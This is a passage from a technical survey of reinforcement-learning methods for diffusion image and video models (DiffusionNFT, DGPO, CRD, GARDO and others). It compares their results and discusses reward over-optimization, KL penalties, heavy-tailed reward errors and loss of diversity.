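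The proof shows that the minimum lies in the direction of v⁺ from v_old, but whether it lies at the right distance depends on κ. The minimum equals v⁺ only where a = κ/2. At high noise levels, a is close to the average q, about 0.5, so κ = 1 puts the minimum near v⁺. Zheng and colleagues also used κ = 0.1 to raise rewards faster, which puts the minimum about ten times as far from v_old as v⁺ is. The sampling model changes before training gets that far, but the theory no longer guarantees an improvement.

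*Reward Score Matching* rewrites the loss in a form that makes the role of bad images clearer. With s = 2q − 1, which runs from −1 for the worst images to 1 for the best, the loss equals

κ · s · ‖ v_θ − (ε − x_0) ‖² + κ · (κ − s) · ‖ v_θ − v_old ‖²

plus a constant. Good images attract the prediction and bad images repel it, while the second term ties it to the old velocity. The two coefficients always add up to κ², which is positive, so even the worst image has a definite best prediction. At κ = 1 and s = −1, that prediction lies exactly as far from v_old as the bad image's own velocity does, on the opposite side. The loser term in Diffusion-DPO has no such stopping point.

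The loss needs only the finished image, its score and fresh noise. It does not contain the probability of the image or of any denoising step, so the training code can discard the trajectory, and any sampler can generate the images. Zheng and colleagues used a fast deterministic sampler, which gave better results than random sampling, especially when PickScore was the reward.

The sampling model is a slowly updated average of the trained model's weights. Replacing it with the latest model after every round sped up early progress but led to collapse, while updating it very slowly made training impractically slow. Weighting noisier states more heavily also made training more stable, while weighting cleaner states more heavily made it collapse.

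### How much faster than Flow-GRPO?

Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 iterations, whereas Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting scores differ because DiffusionNFT trains and generates without classifier-free guidance, while the Flow-GRPO model used it. The original model scores 0.24 without guidance and 0.63 with it.

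In a second comparison, both methods started from the model without guidance and used the same prompts, number of images per round, adapter size, learning rate and number of sampling steps (10). Their samplers and loss functions still differed.

| Training reward | Method | Iterations | Score on that reward | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 4,000 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.248 |
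| GenEval | DiffusionNFT | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.251 |
| Text rendering | Flow-GRPO | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.257 |
| Text rendering | DiffusionNFT | 150 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.246 |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 4,000 | 23.62 | 1.17 | 0.295 |
| PickScore | DiffusionNFT | 2,000 | 24.03 | 1.29 | 0.315 |

Here the two methods reach almost the same GenEval score, but DiffusionNFT is faster, taking between a third and a twenty-fifth of Flow-GRPO's running time across four rewards. After training on GenEval or text rendering, both methods scored lower on ImageReward and HPSv2.1 than the original model with guidance, which scores 0.85 and 0.279. The models trained on text rendering scored lower even though Zheng and colleagues switched guidance back on to measure these two scores.

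Training on several rewards gave a better overall result. After 1,700 iterations on a changing mixture of five rewards, the model scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text rendering without guidance. It also scored 1.49 on ImageReward. ImageReward was not among the five, but it predicts human preferences, as some of the training rewards do, so it is not a fully independent test.

### From pairs to groups

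*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) reaches a similar method from the other direction, by extending Diffusion-DPO. Its method, DGPO, generates a group of images for each prompt and computes their advantages as GRPO does. Images with positive advantages form the good group and the rest form the bad group. If Δe is the change in an image's denoising error relative to the reference model, the loss is

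−log sigmoid( −β′ · [ Σ_good |A| · Δe − Σ_bad |A| · Δe ] )

The weights |A| make the best and worst images count most. They also cancel the unknown constant log Z(c), which requires both groups to have the same total weight. The totals match because advantages always average zero. For the advantages −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the weights in each group add up to 1.79.

DGPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.97, training nearly 30 times faster than Flow-GRPO. It also outperformed Diffusion-DPO in text-rendering tests, both with fresh images and with a fixed set. DGPO did considerably better with fresh images, and deterministic sampling worked better than random sampling. The sampling result suggests that Flow-GRPO benefits from random sampling because the method's mathematics requires it, not because it produces better training images.

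Training on finished images can teach the model their flaws, a problem that policy gradients largely avoid. DGPO generates its training images in about 10 steps to save time, which leaves them slightly blurred, and a model that learns to denoise blurred images learns to produce blur. DGPO therefore does not train at the lowest noise levels, where the network learns fine detail. Without this restriction, text accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.95, but the images looked much worse. DGPO also shares a weakness with Diffusion-DPO. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two groups, so it can fall while the model gets worse at denoising both.

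### Centered rewards and the problem of drift

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each image a definite target. As in DPO, an image's reward differs from its implicit reward by an unknown constant, β · log Z(c). Subtracting the group average from each kind of reward removes this constant. In the earlier three-image example, the rewards were 0, 1 and 2, and the log-ratios at β = 1 were −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. After centering, both lists become −1, 0 and 1.

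Their method, centered reward distillation (CRD), minimizes the squared difference between the two centered lists, estimating the log-ratios from changes in denoising error. Once an image's implicit reward matches its actual reward, the loss stops pushing the implicit reward further. CRD still uses denoising error as a proxy for the likelihood, so it relies more on likelihoods than DiffusionNFT does.

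Zhu and colleagues also criticize methods like DiffusionNFT for allowing too much drift. The second term of the DiffusionNFT loss ties the model to v_old, but v_old follows the model, so many small moves can carry the model far from its pretraining. CRD penalizes moving away from the original model run with guidance, and the penalty is stronger for images with high rewards. It also uses one model to generate images and another to compute log-ratios, so that the second can change more slowly. When the second model changed quickly in a test on text rendering, the images degenerated into plain text on flat backgrounds.

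Their comparison on text rendering shows how much the penalty can matter.

| Model | Text accuracy | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with guidance | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.279 |
| Flow-GRPO without KL penalty | 0.93 | 0.58 | not reported |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.282 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 | 0.196 |
| CRD | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.281 |

Missing guidance probably explains much of why DiffusionNFT's ImageReward score is so low. Zheng and colleagues measured −0.58 for the original model without guidance, and 0.37 for their own text-rendering model with guidance. A closely related method, Advantage Weighted Matching, scored −0.64 without guidance and 0.96 with it in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Drift is still a problem, since 0.37 is well below the original model's score with guidance. CRD avoids that loss, though at lower text accuracy. Its final scores are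 no better than those of Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty, but it trains faster than Flow-GRPO.

### Do the routes share one form?

Several of these methods turn out to be variants of one loss. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, write it as

½ · [ s · ‖ v_θ − (ε − x_0) ‖² + b(s) · ‖ v_θ − v_anchor ‖² ]

where s is a positive or negative weight based on the reward, and b(s) sets how strongly the model stays near an anchor. DiffusionNFT is the case in which the anchor is v_old and b(s) = κ − s. Using the frozen reference model as the anchor with b = 1 gives the same updates as Reinforce Adjoint Matching, a method with a very different derivation. Advantage Weighted Matching also fits, with a constant b. When Choi and colleagues trained an image-to-video model with three such losses and the same rewards, the overall benchmark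 scores were 86.2, 86.3 and 86.6. The choice among these losses made little difference to that total.

*Reward Score Matching* unifies a different set of methods, including policy gradients and reward gradients. It starts from the score, ∇ log p_t, which points from a noisy state towards more probable ones. For the tilted distribution, the ideal score is the reference model's score plus a correction towards higher expected reward. Training fits the network to an estimate of this ideal score.

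Reward-gradient methods estimate the correction by differentiating the reward. Policy gradients estimate it from reward values alone, using the fact that, for a standard Gaussian sample z and a noise level σ,

average of r(x + σz) · z = σ · average of ∇r(x + σz)

For the reward r(x) = 3x, the left-hand side is 3σ, and dividing by σ recovers the slope of 3. So a policy gradient is a noisy estimate of a reward gradient. Reward gradients computed from a one-step image prediction are precise but badly biased in the noisiest states, where the predicted image is unreliable. Policy gradients are unbiased, but they become noisier as the image becomes cleaner.

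Based on this analysis, *Reward Score Matching* concentrates a policy gradient's extra samples on the early, noisy steps when GenEval is the reward, because those steps determine which objects appear and where. It reached a GenEval score of 0.97 with about a fifth of the estimated training compute of *TempFlow-GRPO*. Comparisons with the original Flow-GRPO therefore overstate how far DiffusionNFT and DGPO are ahead of current policy gradients.

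The unification does not cover every method. *Reward Score Matching* states that DiffusionNFT is closely related to its framework but does not reduce to it exactly, and that Diffusion-DPO falls outside it. The velocity-matching loss does not cover training on fixed pairs either. Choi and colleagues mention a competing account that derives both the trajectory methods and the denoising-loss methods from one policy-gradient principle and attributes the gaps between them to noise in their estimates.

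A shared squared-error form is also limited evidence that methods are closely related, because any update that moves the velocity prediction by some vector can be written as a regression towards the moved prediction, treated as a fixed target. The substantive similarity is that many of these methods aim at the same tilted distribution. They differ in how they estimate the direction towards it, which noisy states they train on and how they limit changes to the model, and those choices affect speed and drift.

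### The four routes compared

| Route | Fresh samples? | Differentiable reward? | Feedback | Main approximation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradients over denoising steps | Yes | No | A score for each output | Estimates the gradient from random deviations in a finite number of steps | High: random sampling, stored trajectories and updates at many steps |
| Reward gradients | Yes | Yes | The score and its gradient | Usually shortens the backward pass or predicts the output in one step | Few updates, but a lot of memory |
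| Diffusion-DPO | No | No | Preference pairs | Replaces likelihoods with denoising errors on re-noised outputs | Low: no sampling, and four network evaluations per pair |
| Reinforcement learning through the denoising loss | Yes | No | A score for each output | Estimates the improvement from a small group; some versions also approximate likelihoods | Moderate: fast sampling and no stored trajectories |

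Choi and colleagues estimated that, for a video model with 1.3 billion parameters, one round with 256 videos took 5.8 GPU-hours with their velocity-matching loss, 13.5 with Flow-GRPO and 14.5 with DanceGRPO. Their method saved time by sampling without guidance and training on fewer noise levels, so the difference in GPU-hours depends partly on these settings.

Developers of released models have combined several routes. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes large-scale training with DPO, followed by a smaller stage of GRPO. The technical report for HunyuanImage 3.0 (2025) lists DPO, MixGRPO and a reward-gradient method among the model's training stages. For the video model Seedance 1.0 (2025), ByteDance reports directly maximizing the scores of several reward models. All three reports date from around or before DiffusionNFT's publication in September 2025, so they provide little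 evidence about whether developers have since adopted the denoising-loss route.

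## Over-optimization in image models

The reward used in training is a proxy for the true reward, which is the quality people would see in the images. Over-optimization happens when training keeps raising the proxy reward while the true reward falls. Many researchers call this reward hacking.

*GARDO*, a paper by Haoran He and colleagues, defines the problem by comparing the tuned model with the reference model. Let J(p, r) be the average of reward r over the outputs of model p. A proxy reward is hackable if some model p that maximizes it satisfies

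J(p, r_true) < J(p_ref, r_true)

In that case, people would have been better off with the original model. Over-optimization can begin well before the model becomes worse than the original. Suppose the proxy reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9, while people's ratings of the images rise from 6 to 7 and then fall to 6.5. The second half of training over-optimized the proxy, even though the final model is still better than the original.

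*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to compression. A reward reduces the many properties that people judge in an image to one number, so good and bad images can receive the same score. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better image. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards images unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the score is less reliable. Rule-based rewards are also incomplete. For example, a program may count the objects in an image correctly but measure nothing else about it.

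### Three failures that can occur separately

Researchers sometimes use "reward hacking" to refer to diversity loss and off-support drift as well as over-optimization. Over-optimization makes images worse, diversity loss makes them more alike, and off-support drift leads to images that the reference model would almost never have produced. Each can occur without the other two.

| Images after training | Over-optimization | Diversity loss | Off-support drift |
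|---|---|---|---|
| Varied scenes, all over-saturated in a way the reference model's images sometimes were | Yes | No | No |
| Near-copies of one good image that the reference model could easily have made | No | Yes | No |
| Varied, good images of a kind the reference model almost never made | No | No | Yes |

The second case resembles a Flow-GRPO experiment. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore without a KL penalty, automatic measures of quality did not fall, but different starting noise produced nearly identical images in a single style. An experiment in *GARDO* is close to the third case. After training on prompts for one to nine objects, the model drew eleven objects correctly 18% of the time, up from 1% before.

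Confusing these failures leads to the wrong measurements. *DeRaDiff* (2026) describes three preference-tuned versions of SDXL, with β set to 250, 500 and 750, as severely, moderately and mildly reward hacked. Because the hacking showed up as large changes in contrast and colour, the paper measures its severity by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images. But this distance would also increase if the model had learned to make better photographs.

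### What image models do to raise the score

The flaws depend on the reward. Preference models such as HPS give high scores to vivid colours, so training on them often leads to over-saturated images. Rewards that check for objects lead to simple scenes with the objects in the centre. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that a model trained only on GenEval often drew the right objects but left out the background. *GARDO* shows that, for a prompt about a storefront sign, a model trained using Flow-GRPO with a text-rendering reward produced legible words in noisy images with blurred backgrounds.

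Reward models also misjudge images that have not been optimized. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, generated 27,500 images for 550 prompts and asked three people whether each image matched its prompt. For the prompt "an apple and a deer", ImageReward gave a score of 0.80 to an image people had labeled good and 1.45 to one they had labeled bad. On prompts that specified a number of objects, ImageReward ranked a good image above a bad one about 66% of the time and PickScore about 73%, compared with 50% for random guessing. On prompts that combined two objects, ImageReward reached 77% and PickScore 79%.

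Hong, Kao and colleagues compared the effects of different rewards in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an image generator called Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps under each of four settings:

- HPS
- Grounding DINO, an object detector
- ORM, a vision-language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

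When the reward came from the Grounding DINO detector or ORM, it rose during training while separate measures of human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. With HPS as the reward, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose but the objects matched the prompt less well, and the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the images were still over-saturated. PickScore and two other general measures did not improve consistently in any setting.

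All four settings also produced malformed objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether existing rewards penalize such artifacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, each with one image that had artifacts and one that didn't. A tie counted as half a correct answer.

| Reward | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
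|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The low accuracies have different causes. The aesthetic predictor gave the higher score to the image with artifacts in most pairs, so training on it could encourage artifacts. Grounding DINO usually gave both images the same score, but when its scores differed, it was right 78% of the time. Training on it therefore provides little incentive to avoid or produce artifacts.

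To compute their own reward, ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues prompt a vision-language model with the question of whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and use the probability of the answer "no" as the score. They improved the question's wording with an automatic procedure, using about 200 example images. ArtifactReward had an advantage in this test because they designed it for this task.

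They then added ArtifactReward to each training setting and asked GPT-4o to rate the results. Training the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on HPS alone had lowered its realism rating from 0.55 to 0.47. With ArtifactReward added, realism reached 0.66, but the aesthetic rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58. GPT-4o's ratings also suggest that the falling scores during training exaggerate the harm. The 1-billion-parameter model's overall rating improved under every reward setting. Only the larger model trained on HPS alone ended with a lower overall rating than it started with, meeting the strict definition of a hackable reward.

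Janus-Pro is an autoregressive model, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens, as a language model generates text. These experiments are therefore evidence about the rewards and not about diffusion models. The rewards would have the same gaps in what they measure if used to train a diffusion model, but that model might exploit them differently.

### An early explanation

In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proposed two causes of over-optimization in the training algorithm. The first was that earlier methods scored only the finished image and not the denoising steps that produced it, which they thought could lead to overfitting. Their method, TDPO, trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate a separate reward for every step.

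The other cause Zhang and colleagues proposed was primacy bias, the tendency of reinforcement-learning systems to overfit their early experience. They looked for it in the critic's neurons, some of which were dormant, producing almost no output. Earlier research had found that dormant neurons harm learning and that resetting them helps. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, resetting dormant neurons made over-optimization worse, while periodically resetting active ones reduced it. They concluded that the active neurons carried the bias and the dormant ones limited overfitting. They called the version of their method that resets active neurons TDPO-R.

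"Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models" measured over-optimization by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward and plotting its score on another. At the same training reward, TDPO and TDPO-R scored higher on the second reward than DDPO and AlignProp. DDPO learned faster when it made 100 updates per round instead of 2, but it scored worse on the second reward. The number of updates per round can therefore affect over-optimization even when the reward stays the same.

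Later results weaken the explanation based on denoising steps. Liang and colleagues also trained a critic that estimates a value at every step, and their model still learned to omit backgrounds. When Yan and colleagues compared TDPO with their own method at similar rewards, TDPO lost diversity and details from the prompt. TDPO-R's remedy does not apply to Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO, which have no critic to reset.

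### The KL penalty

The most common remedy is the KL penalty, which keeps the model's outputs close to images that the reward model can score reliably. It also discourages changes that don't affect the reward. For example, if the reward depends only on the lettering on a sign, blurring the background increases the penalty without raising the reward.

Liu and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO on three rewards, with and without the penalty. The three measures on the right come from a separate set of prompts. DeQA measures visible distortions and damaged textures, and the other two estimate human preference.

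| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on that reward | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
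| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

The models reached almost the same training reward with the penalty as without it. For GenEval and text rendering, the penalty prevented most of the loss in DeQA and raised both preference scores above the original model's. For PickScore, its main benefit was preserving diversity. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training took longer with the penalty and that the model still exploited the reward on some prompts.

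These measures may miss some of the damage. In Hong and colleagues' test, DeQA was barely better than chance at recognizing malformed objects, and ImageReward and UnifiedReward were right only about two thirds of the time. *The Image as Its Own Reward* reported that human raters did notice a loss of quality after Flow-GRPO training.

Liang and colleagues are more sceptical of the penalty. In their experiments, it slowed the rise of the reward, but runs with and without it produced images with similar flaws once they reached similar rewards. They conclude that the penalty mainly delays over-optimization. Liu and colleagues' GenEval runs with Flow-GRPO contradict this, since two models with the same reward of 0.95 had very different DeQA scores. Liang and colleagues base their conclusion on the appearance of the images and use a different algorithm without classifier-free guidance, so the penalty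 may work less well in their setting. The Flow-GRPO scores are stronger evidence that the penalty can do more than delay over-optimization.

Other comparisons suggest that the penalty helps but is not the best option. Zhang and colleagues found that resetting active neurons worked better. *iADD* (2026) compares methods at equal reward and then at equal diversity. In those comparisons, a penalty like DPOK's reduced exploitation of the reward, but the paper's own method did better without one.

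Part of the difficulty may be that the penalty acts on the denoising path and only indirectly on the finished images. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual penalty on velocity differences for stability but also adjusts each image's reward according to how the whole group of images compares with the reference model's. At the same training reward, the combination reduced drift by up to 12% and increased diversity by up to 29% compared with the velocity penalty alone.

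### Penalizing only suspicious images

A uniform penalty also limits useful changes. *GARDO* argues that only images with misleadingly high rewards need a penalty. If a proxy reward ranks two images as people would, making the better one more likely does no harm.

The true reward is unknown, so the method looks for images that the proxy rates much more highly than two other reward models do, namely ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. For each reward, let w be the share of images in the batch that a given image beats. The image's uncertainty is then

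w(proxy reward) − average of w(other rewards)

Suppose an image has more accurate lettering than 95% of the batch but beats only 10% on aesthetics and 20% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is its lettering score minus the average of the other two, or 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, so it is probably a poor picture with legible text. The KL penalty applies only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of the batch.

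The method also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the divergence between them passes a threshold, or after a maximum number of steps. Otherwise, the penalty would grow as the model improved and eventually stop it from learning. Finally, the method increases the advantage of good images that differ from the rest of their group.

He et al. tested GARDO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using the Flow-GRPO algorithm with groups of 24 images. They trained for 600 steps on text rendering and 2,000 on GenEval. They did not use HPSv3 or PickScore in training.

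| Training reward | Method | Score on that reward | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | – | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| Text rendering | GRPO, no penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 22.05 | 19.4 |
| Text rendering | GRPO, uniform penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.3 |
| Text rendering | GARDO without diversity term | 0.91 | 9.22 | 22.41 | 19.9 |
| Text rendering | GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.6 |
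| GenEval | GRPO, no penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.9 |
| GenEval | GRPO, uniform penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GenEval | GARDO without diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 20.0 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

The GRPO runs in the table do not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Restoring that division lowered HPSv3 from 8.32 to 8.11 on text rendering and from 6.91 to 6.73 on GenEval. This supports the concern that the division magnifies meaningless differences between rewards, but the division accounts for only a small part of the damage.

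The selective penalty and updated reference together prevented about 60% of the loss in HPSv3 on each task, with almost no reduction in the training reward. Adding the diversity term prevented all the loss on text rendering and most of it on GenEval. The uniform penalty gave even higher HPSv3 scores but left GenEval at 0.81. Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 with a uniform penalty after longer training, so GARDO's clearest advantage is faster training.

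The uniform penalty also made it harder for the model to learn something new. In the counting experiment, accuracy on ten objects was 9% with a strong penalty (β = 0.04), 28% without a penalty and 38% with GARDO.

GARDO can't detect a flaw that all three rewards miss, and ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor did poorly on many of Hong and colleagues' malformed objects. Because GARDO updates the reference model, many small changes can also add up. When He and colleagues extended text-rendering training to 1,400 steps, accuracy rose to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51. When Zhu and colleagues added their own reward-dependent penalty to DiffusionNFT, the model produced fewer plain white backgrounds while the reward stayed high.

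### When reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, raise a more fundamental objection to the KL penalty. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as

proxy reward = true quality + error

and ask how often very large errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Extreme errors are then rare but not rare enough, and a model can exploit them while barely differing from the reference.

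For example, suppose that one in 100 million of the reference model's outputs has an error of 10,000. A tuned model produces these outputs 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The average proxy reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only

0.001 · log( 0.001 / 0.00000001 ) + 0.999 · log( 0.999 ) ≈ 0.01

True quality is almost unchanged because 99.9% of outputs are the same as before. If the errors instead followed a light-tailed exponential distribution, where the probability of exceeding t is e^(−t), a one-in-100-million error would be only about 18. Raising its frequency to 0.1% of outputs would produce the same divergence but increase the average reward by just 0.02.

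Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. The tilted distribution's normalizing constant Z(c) is then infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no optimum. By contrast, they prove that if true quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal model's true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

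They looked for heavy tails in two language reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards, but found none that would raise the average reward much with only a small KL divergence. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

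The theorem applies less directly to current image rewards. GenEval and text accuracy scores can't exceed 1, and a bounded reward rules out this kind of failure. GRPO also provides some protection because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group. In a group of 24 images, a single extreme reward can produce an advantage of at most √23, or about 4.8.

But a bounded reward does not prevent ordinary over-optimization. Training on the bounded GenEval reward without a penalty caused severe damage. The reassuring theorem also fits image models poorly, because their reward errors are not independent of quality. Beyond a certain point, more saturated colours can raise an HPS score while making the image worse. Image models mostly exploit common, systematic errors like this one. A KL penalty can limit this, but it does not guarantee that the images improve.

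### Combining rewards and stopping early

Another approach is to improve the reward. Kim and colleagues compare an image's score for the actual prompt with its scores for similar but incorrect ones. If r_0 is the score for the actual prompt and r_1, r_2 and so on are the scores for the alternatives, the new reward is

exp(r_0/τ) / ( exp(r_0/τ) + exp(r_1/τ) + exp(r_2/τ) + … )

where τ is a temperature. Suppose the prompt asks for two dogs but the image shows three. The reward model might give the image a respectable score of 2 for "two dogs" and 3 for "three dogs". With only that alternative and τ = 1, the new reward is 0.27, which correctly indicates a poor match.

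They then combine the new rewards from ImageReward and PickScore by averaging them, and for some prompts they also subtract the variance of the two rewards as a penalty for disagreement. With the penalty, two rewards of 0.6 give 0.60, whereas rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.51. Across the benchmark, PickScore alone ranked a good image above a bad one 76% of the time. Comparing prompts raised this to 78%, and combining the two models raised it to 82%. In human evaluations of how well images matched their prompts, models trained on the improved reward won twice as often as models trained on the original rewards.

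Combining rewards helps when they have different weaknesses. Liang and colleagues found that adding HPS to GenEval restored richer backgrounds. But the model can do worse on each individual task. Their version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.98 on GenEval when trained on GenEval alone and 0.92 when trained on GenEval, HPS and CLIP together. With enough training, the model still learned shortcuts. An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share, even if it penalizes disagreement between them.

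Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Developers inspect images during training and keep a version of the model from before the images deteriorate. DDPO and AlignProp both relied on it, and Liang and colleagues still recommend it as a practical safeguard. It requires no changes to the algorithm, but it gives up any further improvement. In Liu and colleagues' GenEval runs, stopping early would have left the model with a lower score, whereas a KL penalty allowed it to reach 0.95 with much less damage.

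Zhang and colleagues object that early stopping is hard to scale because it relies on people to inspect the images. Developers could automate it by stopping when a separate quality measure starts to fall, but that measure has to detect the relevant flaw. DeQA would have detected the damage in Flow-GRPO's GenEval run without a penalty, since the DeQA score fell from 4.07 to 2.77, but it might not detect extra limbs on people in sharp, clean images.

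## Loss of diversity in image models

Preference training can make a model's images more alike even when each one still looks good. Someone who asks for four pictures to choose from may then get four versions of the same picture. Diversity within a prompt is the variation among images that the model generates from one prompt with different starting noise. Diversity across prompts is the variation from one prompt to the next. In terms of entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is,

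H(images) = H(images | prompt) + I(images; prompt)

The first term on the right is the average diversity within a prompt, and the second measures how much the images depend on the prompt. A model can lose one and keep the other. It might vary the pose from one portrait to the next but give every image the same glossy finish, whatever the prompt, or it might follow each requested style but always draw the same face.

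### How researchers measure diversity

The simplest measure of diversity is the average distance between pairs of images generated from the same prompt. A common distance is LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network computes at each location in the two images. Moving the same dog across the frame can therefore count as a large difference. DreamSim was trained on people's judgements of similarity and is closer to how a viewer would compare the images. Neither distance measures quality, so noise and malformed objects can raise both.

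The average distance between images can also be the same for a set of repeated pictures as for a set of different ones. If forty images consist of twenty copies each of two pictures that are a distance of 1 apart, the average distance is 0.51, the same as for forty different pictures that are all 0.51 apart.

The Vendi score distinguishes these two sets by estimating the effective number of distinct images in each. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix, which is scaled so that its eigenvalues sum to one. If the two pictures have nothing in common, the set with twenty copies of each scores 2, while a set of forty completely dissimilar images scores 40. The score depends on the sample size and still does not measure image quality.

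Recall is the share of the reference model's images that lie close to at least one of the tuned model's images. It can reveal that whole kinds of image have disappeared, which an average distance may miss. But if training made every image sharper in the same way, recall could fall even though the model lost no variety.

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivGenBench to test whether images change when the prompt does, which none of the measures above check. Its 3,200 prompts specify particular identities, artistic styles, layouts or tones, with 800 prompts for each of these four categories. A model that gives every requested style the same look scores poorly, even if its images for any one prompt vary widely.

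### What the objective does to the spread

Diversity can fall because the objective favours a narrow distribution, because training fails to reach the objective's optimum, or because the reward model gives one style higher scores. The example with images A, B and C, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2, isolates the effect of the objective. The last column is the exponential of the entropy, which equals the Vendi score if the three images are completely dissimilar.

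| Distribution | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| Exact optimum, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Exact optimum, β = 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 1.2 |

A moderate reward makes the rare images about as likely as the common one, so diversity rises. With a weaker penalty, the model produces mostly image C. With no penalty, if one image has the highest reward, the optimal model produces only that image. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes the same point about language models.

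Images of one kind can also become more alike while every kind survives. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) works out the exact optimum for a reference distribution made of several Gaussian clusters with variance σ². The reward falls with the squared distance from a target. The optimum has the same number of clusters, each with variance

σ² · τ² / (σ² + τ²), where τ² = β/2

If σ² is 1, the variance of each cluster falls to 0.5 when β = 2 and to 0.09 when β = 0.2. The clusters also move towards the target. This result depends on the reward having a single peak. A reward that was the same for all good images would not reduce the variety among them.

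### Is the objective designed to collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the standard objective often has a narrow optimum, so even perfect training would lose diversity. They compare the probabilities of two outputs, a and b, under the tilted distribution:

log( p_tilt(a) / p_tilt(b) ) = log( p_ref(a) / p_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

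If the reference model produces two outputs equally often, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward output about 10^43 times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues call this value of β common for language models.

If the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the ratio stays the same at every β. A rare good output then never catches up with a common one. A rarer output with a higher reward draws level at exactly one value:

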